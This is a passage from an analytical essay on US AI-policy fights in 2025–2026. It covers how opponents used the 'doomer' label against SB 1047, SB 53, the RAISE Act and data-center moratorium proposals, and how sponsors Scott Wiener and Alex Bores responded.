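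Some evidence of Chinese interference appeared in August 2026, when X said it had found about 200 accounts, apparently from a Chinese bot farm, posting against American data centers (Axios, *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, 2026). They made up about one in a thousand of the 200,000 accounts that X linked to suspected Chinese influence operations. If X is right, somebody in China thinks it useful to stir up this opposition. But fake accounts can join a campaign without its real members knowing, and these accounts were arguing about data centers and energy, not safety laws.

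Public opinion is also a simpler reason for American politicians to support AI rules. In a survey described in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 41% of Americans said federal regulation wouldn't go far enough, and 27% said it would go too far.

### How much the laws could slow anyone down

SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose some paperwork on American developers, but neither makes them wait for permission to release a model. For the large companies with the heaviest duties, New York's maximum fine for a first violation is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. A delay from this paperwork seems unlikely to decide who leads the world in AI, and nobody appears to have published a measurement suggesting that it could.

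New York's act also covers models that companies deploy in the state, wherever they developed them. As written, it would hold a Chinese company to the same duties as OpenAI if the company had enough revenue and offered a frontier model to New Yorkers, although the state might find those duties harder to enforce.

Opponents had a stronger case against SB 1047 and New York's original bill, which required more than paperwork. A licensing agency could cause longer delays. If it took three months to license each model, and Chinese laboratories were only a few months behind, the delay might well matter. The argument is much stronger against a licensing system or a pause than against the two laws that governors have signed, and people who use it should specify which rule they mean.

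How much a delay matters also depends on the size of the American lead. The Decoder reported that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had shrunk from double digits in early 2024 to almost nothing by early 2025. More recent scores show a clearer American lead. In September 2026 Xiaomi said its new model had scored 46.3 on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, according to SiliconANGLE. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the index with 58. Points on an index don't translate directly into months, though, and a company may have better unreleased models.

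A small lead is easier to lose, which supports the argument made by opponents of regulation. But Chinese laboratories did much of their catching up before SB 53 became law, and SB 1047 never became law, so neither bill can have caused that progress.

### Chips

A country that wants to stay ahead in AI can also try to slow its rival down. Training a frontier model takes many advanced chips, and export controls limit which of them American companies can sell to China. Nolan reported that Amodei, whom critics often call a doomer although he rejects the word, has urged the government to tighten those controls. Huang has argued against such policies. He warned in October 2025 that what harms China can often harm the United States as well, sometimes more, according to Ma (2025).

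The man who complains about doomers wants to increase sales to China of what it needs to build AI, while the man accused of being a doomer wants to reduce them. If supporting SB 53 helps China because the bill might delay American companies by a few days, then selling Chinese companies the chips to train rival models would seem to help China much more directly.

Huang's counterargument, which he gave to Stratechery, is that the United States has to win at every level of the industry, from chips to applications, and that export controls sacrifice the chips to protect the models. He said China produces half of the world's AI researchers and contributes more open-source software than any other country. If Chinese developers build on American chips, he argued, their software will run best on American technology when it spreads to other countries. He expects China to develop its own chips if they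 can't get American ones, and pointed out that Huawei had just had a record year and that five or six Chinese chip companies had gone public.

Nvidia would make a lot of money from this policy, so people who reject Amodei's arguments because Anthropic might profit should treat Huang's with the same suspicion. China also might not cooperate. The Trump administration banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip and later relented, but by March 2026 the Chinese government was obstructing those sales.

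Export controls also give supporters of safety rules their best reply to the argument about China. Someone who fears both a catastrophe and a Chinese victory can support modest rules at home and strict limits on chip sales, so that American companies have time to be careful without losing their lead. Supporters of this plan are not trying to hand the lead to China, but the plan depends on the controls working. Huang may be right that the controls will merely push China to become independent sooner.

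### Talking to China

Opponents' best reply is that supporters of a slowdown have no way to make China join it. A pause that only American companies observed would give Chinese companies time to catch up, and China might sign an agreement and then break it in secret.

Events in September 2026 slightly weakened the assumption that China won't cooperate. After President Xi Jinping visited Washington, the Trump administration announced a channel for the two governments to warn each other about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). That same month, The Dossier had mocked the idea of an AI deal with China as a second Paris climate agreement. Trump's dialogue is much less than a deal, but if talking to Beijing about the dangers of AI amounts to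 surrender, that criticism applies to his administration too.

On the left, Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* complained instead that little of substance had come of the summit and that the leaders had talked mostly about trade and resources. It regards the Chinese threat as a pretense that technology executives and White House officials use to justify an unpopular industry. That goes too far, since Chinese models are good enough to compete with American ones. But it is right that a dialogue doesn't commit either country to slow down, so the announcement is weak evidence of what China would do if the United States proposed a binding limit.

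## The label applied to rules that have nothing to do with catastrophe

In 2025 and 2026 legislators also proposed many AI rules about more ordinary harms, such as high electricity bills, biased hiring software and chatbots that encourage children to hurt themselves. Opponents sometimes called supporters of these rules doomers too, mostly in arguments about jobs and data centers. They seem to have used other words in arguments about discrimination and children's chatbots.

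### Jobs

In June 2025 David Sacks told an Amazon conference in Washington that he didn't expect AI to cause "a giant wave of unemployment". Dario Amodei of Anthropic had just warned that unemployment could reach 20% within a few years. Struyk's *Trump AI czar hits back at ‘doomer cult’ and mass-unemployment fears* reported that Sacks criticized a "doomer cult" that, in his view, overestimated job losses, underestimated economic growth and supported restrictive regulation. Quartz's *Trump AI czar doesn't think the tech will lead to a giant* also reported that he used the phrase for people who predict mass job loss.

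Unemployment of 20% would be terrible, but an economist could predict it and still put her P(doom) at zero. Sacks also had arguments against the forecast that didn't depend on calling anyone a cult. He said that AI could replace parts of a job much more easily than a whole job, and that it might raise economic growth to 4% or 5%. He admitted that some workers would need retraining.

When Sacks spoke, Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, including laws against hiring discrimination and explicit deepfakes. Struyk doesn't report Sacks calling the moratorium's opponents doomers, and the label would have fit many of them poorly. They included 37 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*, from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office. Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect her state's law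 against AI imitations of musicians' voices. James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, was worried about children, deepfakes, self-driving cars and data privacy, according to Pluribus News' *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium*.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, rejected the jobs forecast about as firmly as Sacks did. He told Fox Business that history showed it was "absolutely not true" that people would end up with fewer jobs (*Lawmakers debate AI's impact on white-collar jobs as disruption fears grow*, 2026). But he called the subject "healthy to talk about" and said some displaced workers would need a safety net.

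Some jobs bills don't depend on a forecast of job losses. In October 2026 Senator Ron Wyden introduced one that would double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). A senator who agreed with Sacks could vote for it as insurance, since the extra weeks would cost nothing unless unemployment rose.

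### Data centers

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont called for a moratorium on new data centers in December 2025. Instapundit's *THE DEARTH OF STALIN* (2025) quoted an article titled "Socialists Are the New Luddites (And They May Have a Point)". The article condemned socialism but said Sanders had a legitimate point, because people who know AI well also expect it to replace many workers. The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, so calling someone a Luddite is close to calling them a "decel". Sanders said in February that people had seen his proposal as "a radical, fringe and Luddite idea" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*).

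Bove's *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’* (2026) reports that Sacks's January 2026 warning about pessimism was partly about Sanders's proposal, though "doomer" was Bove's word. Sacks also worried about "1,200 different AI laws in the states", but a count like that treats a ban on explicit deepfakes the same as SB 53.

Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced their bill in March. It would stop work on AI data centers that use more than 20 megawatts until Congress passed laws to keep them from raising electricity bills or harming the environment, according to Mother Jones' *Bernie Sanders and AOC are pushing a moratorium on data center construction* (2026). Those laws would also have to protect workers, privacy, civil rights and "the future of humanity".

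The moratorium bill is only partly about ordinary harms. Its sponsors, and not just its opponents, have connected data centers to human extinction. They described the bill as a pause "to ensure the safety of humanity" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*), and Sanders talked about "our very survival as human beings on this planet" at the press conference (Los Angeles Times, *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium*, 2026).

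Chris Talgo of the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, used the label most directly in Townhall's *Democratic Socialism Doomerism* (2026). He accused the Democratic Socialists of America (DSA) of moving from climate alarmism to "data center doomerism". His examples included the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill and two congressional candidates, Angie Nixon in Florida and Brad Lander in New York. As Talgo quotes her, Nixon complained that data centers threaten society while a few billionaires profit. Lander said there was "a non-negligible chance that AI could lead to human extinction".

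Lander's statement is about extinction, but "non-negligible" is much weaker than "probably". Nixon's isn't about extinction. Talgo also quoted a dictionary entry in which doomers often think nothing can be done, which hardly describes people campaigning for a law. On the merits, he argued that closed-loop cooling, which reuses water, had solved data centers' water problem. Even if he's right, that doesn't address residents' objections to their electricity bills.

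Other opponents of the moratorium criticized it without using the label. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told the Los Angeles Times that the moratorium would eliminate hundreds of thousands of well-paid jobs and billions in local tax revenue. Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, refused to "help hand the lead in AI to China". Reason's *AI Relies on Data Centers* (2026) quoted Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who suggested renaming the bill the "Hand China the Lead on AI Act", and Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, who called it "idiocy". These attacks are about what the bill would do, not what its supporters believe about the end of the world. President Trump insulted opponents of data centers in a different way, saying that only communities that want to be "backwards and poor" would resist them, according to The Nation's *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take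 on Data Centers*.

Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, also wants limits on data centers. His aide told reporters that he was "an AI skeptic" because of what chatbots were doing to children, according to Newsmax's *DeSantis Breaks With Trump on AI Policy* (2026). DeSantis has said that utilities shouldn't make residents pay for a data center's power, but he has also said that he wants no part of a society run by AI that "you're not going to be able to control". The second statement is at least as close to a doomer's fear as anything Talgo quoted from Nixon.

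### The documented cases

The nine cases below come mainly from news and opinion searches, which turn up statements by officials and columnists far more easily than social media posts. They are not a random sample, so they can't show how common this use of the label is. The table includes "Luddite" as a close equivalent. It also includes Marc Andreessen's 2023 remark about people "paid to be doomers", because he applied the phrase to AI ethicists.

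| Date | Speaker and words | Target | Measure | Harm at issue | Sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Andreessen: "paid to be doomers" | AI ethicists, safety experts and risk researchers | None in particular | Bias, surveillance and labor conditions, for many of the ethicists | Affiliation |
| June 2025 | Sacks: "doomer cult" | People who predict mass job loss and want strict rules | AI regulation in general | Unemployment | Belief, but about jobs; position |
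| August 2025 | Sacks: a post against "doomer" narratives that also called job-loss fears overhyped (Lichtenberg) | People with gloomy forecasts about AI | None in particular | Job loss, among others | Belief |
| November 2025 | Sacks: "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg) | Donors and groups he blamed for public distrust of AI | None in particular | Distrust that others trace to jobs, privacy and the economy | Affiliation |
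| December 2025 | Article quoted by Instapundit: "the New Luddites" | Sanders and other socialists | Proposed data center moratorium | Job loss, concentrated wealth | Position |
| January 2026 | Sacks: "fit of pessimism"; Bove added "doomer mindset" | Sanders and state legislators | Proposed moratorium; state AI laws | Various | Position |
| February 2026 | Sanders, recalling his critics: "Luddite" | Sanders | Proposed moratorium | Land, water and electricity costs | Position |
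| September 2026 | Sacks: "doomer groups", quoted by PJ Media in an article partly about data centers | Jacob Coxon; in the article, also Democrats | Local opposition to data centers | Building near homes | Affiliation |
| October 2026 | Talgo: "data center doomerism" | Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez and DSA candidates | AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Electricity bills, climate, jobs, civil rights, "the future of humanity" | Belief, widened to pessimism in general; position |

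Five of the nine entries in the table are from Sacks, and in one of those a reporter supplied the word "doomer." The table is therefore better evidence of how one influential official talked than of how opponents of regulation talk in general.

"Decel" doesn't appear in the table, although it would describe the moratorium's supporters better than "doomer" does. Sanders's office called the bill "a reasonable pause to the development of AI", and "decel" literally describes anyone who wants such a pause, whether they are worried about extinction or electricity bills.

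### Discrimination and children's chatbots

Colorado passed the first broad state law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024. It covered AI used in decisions about jobs, housing, health care and insurance. Critics called the law heavy-handed and unworkable, according to Colorado Politics' *AI’s rapid growth spurs regulatory reaction in Colorado* (2026). A news search found no examples of "doomer" being used in connection with the law.

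Opponents got most of what they wanted anyway. Legislators repealed the law before it took effect and replaced it with a narrower one, which Governor Jared Polis signed on May 14, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* (2026). The new law mainly requires companies to tell people when software materially influences such a decision and to explain the decision if it goes against them. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both bills, blamed the repeal on the "massive amounts of money" technology companies had spent, according to Westword's *"Massive Amounts of Money" Doomed Colorado's Landmark 2024 AI Law, Says Sponsor* (2026).

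In October the US Chamber of Commerce was still objecting, this time to the draft rules for the replacement law and a separate Colorado law on chatbots. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) asked for at least twelve months to comply and complained that the state had published no estimate of the cost. Unlike a remark about doomers, these complaints are specific enough for a regulator to revise the rules in response.

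Westword reported that Elon Musk's company xAI, joined by the Justice Department, had sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law. Musk had signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause in AI development and had cautiously supported California's SB 1047. People who worry about powerful AI evidently don't always support rules about hiring software.

A search of arguments about children's chatbots also found no use of the label. The GUARD Act, a Senate bill to ban AI companions for minors, passed the Judiciary Committee 22–0 in April 2026, according to The Western Journal's *Senators Push Crackdown on AI Chatbots* (2026). Its supporters include Megan Garcia, whose teenage son killed himself after talking with a chatbot. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to the bill on privacy and free speech grounds.

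The phrase closest to the label was "moral panic", which Andreessen had used for the fear of AI in 2023. Ambrose (2026) warned legislators against it in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. But Ambrose accepted that chatbots had caused documented harms, and recommended parental controls and targeted safeguards. Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, argued that some state bills could force companies to collect more data about users, according to Transformer's *Six states, one playbook*. Applying the label to everyone behind such bills would include Google, which supported those in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona.

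My explanation for the label's absence here is partly a guess. People use "doomer" to mock a prediction, but parents like Garcia are describing something that has already happened. Calling them doomers would also be cruel, and most politicians can see that. I did not search separately for examples involving deepfake bills, so their absence means little.

### Two ways the word stretches

The "doomer" label can spread from one person to everyone allied with her. Sacks said on his podcast that Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who had resigned with a warning about extinction, was "clearly working with these doomer groups". PJ Media quoted this in an article that began with data centers and called the wider campaign an "anti-AI information op". The article conceded that people were understandably angry about data centers near their homes, but by the end it seemed to treat a homeowner who complained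 about one as part of the same operation as Coxon.

Coalitions make it easy to apply the label to demands unrelated to catastrophe. In April 2026, The Tech Oversight Project and 13 other groups asked Democrats in Congress to reject Leading the Future's endorsement. The signers worked on children's safety, disability rights, technology companies and AI safety, according to The Tech Oversight Project's *Disavow Support from Trump-Backed AI Super PACs* (2026). The published excerpts mention rising costs, children, jobs and deepfakes, but not extinction. An opponent could call it a doomer letter because AI safety groups signed it, but signing it doesn't mean that a disability group expects AI to cause a catastrophe.

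People can also extend the label from forecasts of extinction to any negative view of AI, as Sacks did when he applied it to job losses. People used "doomer" about oil and the climate before they applied it to AI, and in that older sense a person can be a doomer about water supplies. Talgo could say this in his defense. But readers in October 2026 had just spent a month hearing about extinction, and Talgo himself conflated the two subjects.

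In the passage that PJ Media quoted, Sacks asked where the evidence was for Coxon's warning. That is a reasonable question about extinction, but it doesn't rebut a family's complaint that its electricity bill has gone up, because the family can produce the bill.

Opponents can fairly group these people together when they combine their demands, as some do. Common Dreams' *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium* asked Democrats to support both a moratorium and a ban on "superintelligence". By then, more than 500 organizations had joined the call for a moratorium.

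The grouping is a poor guide to individuals, though. Representative Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, introduced the House version of the GUARD Act, which would keep AI companions away from children. Axios reported that when his opponent in the June primary tried to make an issue of a huge data center project in the state, Moore stressed data centers' importance to national security.

### Critics who reject the extinction forecasts

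Some harsh critics of the technology industry also object to talk of extinction. Alex Hanna is head of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by former Google AI ethics researchers. In 2024, KQED reported, she said California's SB 1047 showed that legislators were focusing too much on existential risk and too little on discrimination. She would rather they consider banning facial recognition in criminal investigations, where it has already led to racial discrimination.

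A California bill closer to Hanna's priorities failed the same summer. AB 2930 would have banned discriminatory AI in areas such as housing and health care, with a $25,000 fine per violation. Nearly 100 companies opposed it, including Pfizer and the dating app company Bumble, neither of which had an obvious stake in the debate over AI catastrophe. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, which lobbied for AB 2930, still called the passage of Wiener's bill important progress. Her support for both bills shows that someone concerned with discrimination can also back a bill labeled "doomer."

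AI safety advocates don't always want these allies either. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, a post on a site that mirrors LessWrong, warned that the safety movement could become associated with arguments about data centers that were "both wrong and very partisan". It predicted that people like Sacks would cite the moratorium as evidence that AI regulation was just left-wing populism. Talgo's column roughly fits that prediction, since it presents the moratorium as a socialist scare.

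The American Prospect, a left-wing magazine, scorned congressional Democrats' reaction to Coxon's warning. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) called the public reaction "mass panic" and asked why anyone should panic when the government could use existing laws. They suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI might want to slow down because of money troubles, not safety, and called the companies' plan to police themselves "cartelization". Sacks made a similar accusation that month.

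Nobody seems to have called Wimbish or Dayen a doomer by name. But Sacks's claim that donors paid for the public's distrust of AI doesn't explain the views of these two writers, who distrust the AI companies and also think the frightened Democrats are being ridiculous.

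## How the bills' sponsors answered

Scott Wiener denied being a doomer at least twice in the summer of 2024, but he and Alex Bores spent far more time on other replies. They described their bills as ordinary safety rules, cited AI companies' own promises and warnings, and attacked the people campaigning against them, though Bores also thanked his opponents. A good answer to one charge can be irrelevant to another, as when a sponsor shows that his bill is mild but not who paid his advisers. This section covers only Wiener's and Bores's replies, though Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Senate, may have given his own.

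### The bills as ordinary safety law

Wiener usually replied that SB 1047 required very little. In *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (Wiener, 2024), dated May 20, he listed three harsher ideas he had rejected: automatic liability for any damage a model caused, a state license before release, and a right for any member of the public to sue. Under his bill, only the attorney general could sue. He called this approach "light touch" regulation, a phrase he repeated to Goldman in July, to NPR (2024), and in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, a press release from his office.

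Wiener went into more detail on July 1 in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024). Y Combinator had claimed that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse of their software. Wiener replied that perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, so an honest mistake about a model wouldn't be perjury. Both firms had also predicted that companies would leave California. He answered that the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state, so a company couldn't avoid it by moving its headquarters to Texas. The claims he was correcting were about the bill, and he didn't mention doomers, effective altruism or donors in the letter.

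"Light touch" was still a generous description, because the bill gave the state a serious power, even if it would rarely use it. Wiener acknowledged in May that the attorney general could stop a company from releasing a model by proving that its behavior posed an imminent threat to public safety. He sometimes described the bill less modestly himself. In July he called it "a big bill", though "not hardcore", in a newsletter interview that survives in a blog repost (Piper, 2024).

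Bores made a similar argument for the RAISE Act in *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign* (Bores, 2026), his June 16 essay in The Nation. He wrote that the act requires the kind of "basic transparency that most industries take for granted", one sentence after calling it the strongest AI safety law in the country. Both descriptions can be true if the other laws are weak. Calling the requirements basic would reassure a reader who worries about regulation, and calling the law the strongest would reassure a reader who worries about AI.

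This kind of reply works best when "doomer" refers to a person's policy position. Neither man could deny that he supported regulation, but each could argue that such rules are normal and that people aren't called doomers for wanting car makers to test their brakes. The argument doesn't show what a sponsor fears or who advised him.

### Experts and company promises

Bores cited his technical credentials, writing in his essay that he had spent nearly a decade in the technology industry and was the first Democrat with a computer science degree to win any office in New York State. He argued that AI companies feared him because he understood their business. Think Big used the same career against him in its ad about Palantir. His essay mentions Palantir only as the company that one of his opponents' donors co-founded.

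When the host of the Lawfare podcast asked Wiener, a lawyer, how a developer would carry out the tests his bill required, he said, "I'm not a technologist." He relied on other people's expertise, and in his July letter he pointed out that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had endorsed SB 1047. In a statement from his office after the veto, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he said that "some of the leading AI minds on the planet" had crafted the bill and called it absurd to imply that it had no basis in evidence.

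Wiener was replying to Newsom, who had asked for rules based on evidence. His reply was awkward because it seemed to confirm the suspicion that outsiders had written the bill. Nathan Calvin had been more careful in May, when he described his group's role as technical advice.

Sponsors can cite expertise to rebut a charge of ignorance, such as Nancy Pelosi's comment that the bill was "ill informed". Expertise doesn't rebut the "doomer" label, because some of the people most worried about AI, including Hinton and Bengio, are experts on it.

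Wiener had a better argument in the companies' own statements, which would make them doomers too if the word meant anyone who feared AI's risks. The large laboratories had promised the White House, and later an international summit in Seoul, to test their models for dangerous capabilities. His July letter said that the bill would turn those promises into law, because companies might abandon them when their leaders changed or competition grew. After the veto, he added that the companies themselves admitted the risks were real and increasing.

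This shows that the fear wasn't confined to a fringe, though not that it was justified. Someone who shares David Sacks's suspicions would say that companies exaggerate the danger for their own benefit. A company can also sincerely promise to run tests and still object to a law that lets the state sue over them. In August 2024 Wiener said that his bill, SB 1047, only asked companies to keep their word. But a year later, in *Sen. Scott Wiener on California Senate Bill 53* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), he described it as "a liability law", which explains well why the companies disliked it.

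He also thought some of his opponents contradicted themselves. He told Piper that they dismissed the danger as science fiction and called people who focused on safety a cult, then said they couldn't possibly accept liability if a catastrophe happened. Liability for an impossible event should cost nothing, but the bill also required testing and paperwork whether or not a catastrophe ever came. And the people talking about cults may not have been the same people who worried about lawsuits.

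### The "AI dividend"

Bores also made the argument about companies' own warnings when he discussed jobs. During his campaign he proposed direct payments to Americans that would begin "if and when AI meaningfully displaces American workers", according to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth*. The money would come from a modest tax on AI use, government stakes in the companies that build frontier models, and changes to tax rules that reward investment in AI when it leads to less work. Some of the money would also pay for job training and government oversight of AI.

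Bores compared the unemployment plan to fire insurance, which people buy without expecting their house to burn down. He said the government had to take mass job loss seriously because the makers of AI were openly trying to replace all human labor. His comparison is the clearest reply he or Wiener gave to the idea that anyone who prepares for a disaster must be predicting one. Bores applied it only to unemployment, but it also works for extinction.

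He was less cautious in his essay, where he forecast that tens of millions of workers "face displacement" and wrote that the disruption had already arrived. A critic who uses "doomer" for gloomy predictions about jobs, as Sacks did in 2025, could quote that sentence against him.

Bores also challenged AI companies to support the dividend, and told Axios that if they didn't, their warnings about jobs were "window dressing". Sacks later set Anthropic a similar test when he told it to slow down without waiting for a law. Both tests are too strict, because a company can believe its own forecast and still think a tax on AI is a bad response.

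### Friends and enemies

Wiener partly answered the charge about affiliation on Lawfare in October 2025. Kevin Frazier, one of the hosts, said critics had accused him of holding "cloak and dagger type sessions" and hearing only one side. Wiener attributed the accusations to "conspiracy-brain" on X. He said he had published an outline of SB 1047 in September 2023 and texted the link to venture capitalists and others who he thought might dislike it, but got very little response. Before introducing the bill, he sent a draft to several people who later opposed it, and some of them told him it looked reasonable.

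If this is accurate, it answers the charge of secrecy well. But Wiener said in the same interview that the bill had grown out of a series of dinners and salons. The guests included people from AI laboratories who worried that companies' voluntary pledges were not enough. He had told Piper much the same in 2024. His account confirms his critics' suspicion that people worried about AI gave him the idea. He didn't name the guests or say whether effective altruist donors had funded any of them.

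Alan Rozenshtein, the other host, described Wiener as part of the AI safety movement, "very broadly construed". Wiener neither accepted nor rejected the description. He said that most people fall somewhere between effective altruists and accelerationists, and that the federal government wanted "pure accelerationism".

In 2024 Wiener also had to answer the opposite charge, that big technology companies had drafted the bill for their own benefit. At a town hall that year he said that the big companies "have not been cheerleading for this bill, to put it mildly", according to Transformer's *Wiener*. He made the same point in August on Lawfare, in *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047* (Frazier, Wiener and Patja, 2024), noting that Google and Meta opposed it. Their opposition is good evidence that they hadn't drafted the bill, but it isn't evidence against the view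 that effective altruists had drafted it.

Pluribus News' *California senator urges passage of pioneering AI safety bill* reported that Wiener complained of his opponents' "fearmongering" about SB 1047, a word critics of AI safety often use about its supporters. His complaint had merit, since Y Combinator had told start-up founders that they could go to prison under the bill, which didn't apply to them.

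Bores mostly answered attacks on his supporters by attacking his opponents' donors. On the day Josh Vlasto's comment about "doomer supporters" appeared, Bores released a statement about "AI Goliaths" and "AI oligarchs" and criticized the super PAC's links to Trump's donors, City & State reported. In his essay, he named Marc Andreessen's firm, Greg Brockman, Joe Lonsdale and the AI search company Perplexity.

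The donors' names can't show whether Bores's supporters are doomers, though voters may reasonably want to know who pays for an attack. The reply also left Bores open to the same criticism. His essay, which doesn't mention Anthropic, says the only answer to "organized money" is "organized people", but by the time he wrote it, groups with Anthropic money were spending heavily to support him.

Sometimes he welcomed the attacks. In November 2025 he thanked the super PAC in WIRED "for their partnership" in drawing attention to AI regulation, according to City & State. In his essay he recalled Franklin Roosevelt telling a crowd in 1936 that he welcomed the hatred of the rich, and wrote that Leading the Future's spending was a kind of credential. Rich people's opposition suggests that a law would hurt their interests, but it doesn't show that the law is good, because they would also oppose a useless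 law that hurt them.

He evidently minded attacks on his record more than attacks on his bill. In January his campaign complained in its cease-and-desist letter that the Palantir ad had injured "his personal and professional standing". He also argued that a victory would show other politicians that they could survive this kind of spending, but he lost the primary a week after the essay appeared.

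### Changing the text

Wiener's most practical reply was to amend the bill. By July 2024 he had clarified that developers didn't have to be able to shut down models that had left their possession, and that anyone who heavily modified an open model would take over responsibility for it. In August he told Lawfare that he was "not wedded" to the new state division that many companies disliked. The Nation (2024) reported that he liked the "bulk" of Anthropic's suggestions but was reluctant to give up enforcement that could begin before any harm had happened.

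Some critics were unimpressed by the changes to the bill. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, told Goldman that they didn't address the feedback he had given Wiener. Daniel Jeffries, who runs an AI start-up, had read every version and thought they were all essentially the same.

SB 53 was a much larger concession. Wiener started with the two least controversial parts of SB 1047, a public computing cluster and whistleblower protections, then added recommendations from a working group Newsom had set up. By his count, two of the group's members had opposed SB 1047. He told Lawfare that under the new law a company could even admit to having no safety policy, and that he was relying on embarrassment to prevent this.

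A sponsor can amend a bill to meet objections, but people who suspect the sponsor's motives will treat each amendment as a tactic. In 2024 Garry Tan dismissed SB 1047's supporters with "EA just doing EA things". But in 2026, Semafor reported, he backed another of Wiener's bills, the BASED Act, which aims to stop the largest technology companies from stifling smaller competitors.

Bores had less control over Governor Hochul's changes to his own act. He wrote in his essay that "we won" that dispute, although the amended act was mostly weaker.

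| What the reply does | Sponsor and date | Words | Source | Charge it meets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denies the belief | Wiener, August 2024 | "I'm not a doomer" | Frazier and colleagues | That he expects catastrophe |
| Calls the bill ordinary | Wiener, July 2024 | "a focused, narrow, and light touch approach" | Wiener's July letter | That supporting regulation makes him a doomer |
| Calls the bill ordinary | Bores, June 2026 | "basic transparency that most industries take for granted" | Bores | The same |
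| Cites expertise | Wiener, September 2024 | "some of the leading AI minds on the planet" | Senator Scott Wiener's office | That the bill is ignorant |
| Cites expertise | Bores, June 2026 | "someone who understands their business" | Bores | The same |
| Cites the companies | Wiener, September 2024 | "acknowledge that the risks these models present to the public are real" | Senator Scott Wiener's office | That only a fringe is worried |
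| Cites the companies | Bores, during the primary campaign | "their goal is to replace all human labor" | Axios | The same, but about jobs |
| Disputes secret influence | Wiener, October 2025 | "conspiracy theories" | Frazier and colleagues | Affiliation, in part |
| Attacks the donors | Bores, January 2026 | "The AI oligarchs have endless resources" | City & State | None; it questions the accuser |
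| Welcomes the attack | Bores, November 2025 | "I want to thank [the PAC] for their partnership" | City & State | None |
| Changes the text | Wiener, July 2024 | "We've made significant changes in response to constructive feedback" | Goldman | Complaints about the bill's drafting |

### What they said about extinction

Wiener clearly denied being a doomer, but he never gave a P(doom) of his own. In July 2024 he told Piper, "I'm not a doomer in any respect," just after saying how excited he was about AI. On August 5 Frazier asked for his P(doom). Wiener recalled that Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, had said 15%, which he called "still concerning", and that other people said 40% or 1%. He then said he wasn't focused on doomsday. He was worried about criminals using AI to shut down a power grid or the banking system, which he contrasted with robots "taking over".

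Someone could think that extinction has a 15% chance and still prefer to work on power grids, so this answer doesn't quite state what he believed. He may have avoided a figure because an opponent would have put any answer above zero in a newsletter. When he summarized the bill's definition of critical harm on the podcast, he also left out serious crimes that a model commits with little human oversight. The final text covered these crimes, which his press releases called "automated crime".

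His May letter is better evidence against the charge that he believed AI would probably destroy humanity. In it he wrote that existing models couldn't cause the harms the bill covered, that the next generation probably couldn't either, and that "maybe frontier AI models never will". But he was trying to reassure developers, and elsewhere in the letter he cited experts who thought dangerous capabilities could appear "very soon".

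His tone varied with the audience and the occasion. After the veto, when he no longer had to win over developers, he spoke of decisions that affected "the future of the planet" and of acting before a catastrophe. This was the closest he came to talking about extinction, though politicians say similar things about many subjects. When he warned of "a very bad result for humanity" in his July letter, he was expressing a concern that an accelerationist could share, that a disaster could destroy public trust in AI and hold the technology back.

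By October 2025 his list of concerns had grown to include job losses, discrimination and chatbots that encourage children to kill themselves. His example of a catastrophe was still a chemical weapon. In all these statements he feared terrible accidents and crimes, and didn't say that humanity would probably die out. He made them all after introducing SB 1047, when he had a political reason to sound moderate, so they are somewhat weaker evidence than earlier remarks would be.

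Bores's replies reveal less about his views on catastrophic risk. His essay discusses jobs, children's brains, the environment and who will control the technology, but not extinction or loss of control. His January statement and the reported parts of his dividend plan don't mention them either. He was speaking to voters in a Democratic primary, where jobs and billionaires were safer subjects, and he may have said more about catastrophe elsewhere. The RAISE Act, which he sponsored, covers serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human intervention, so he had at least thought about models acting on their own. Vlasto's charge was about Bores's supporters, so even a full account of his own views wouldn't have answered it.

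## What the bills' supporters actually believed about AI risk

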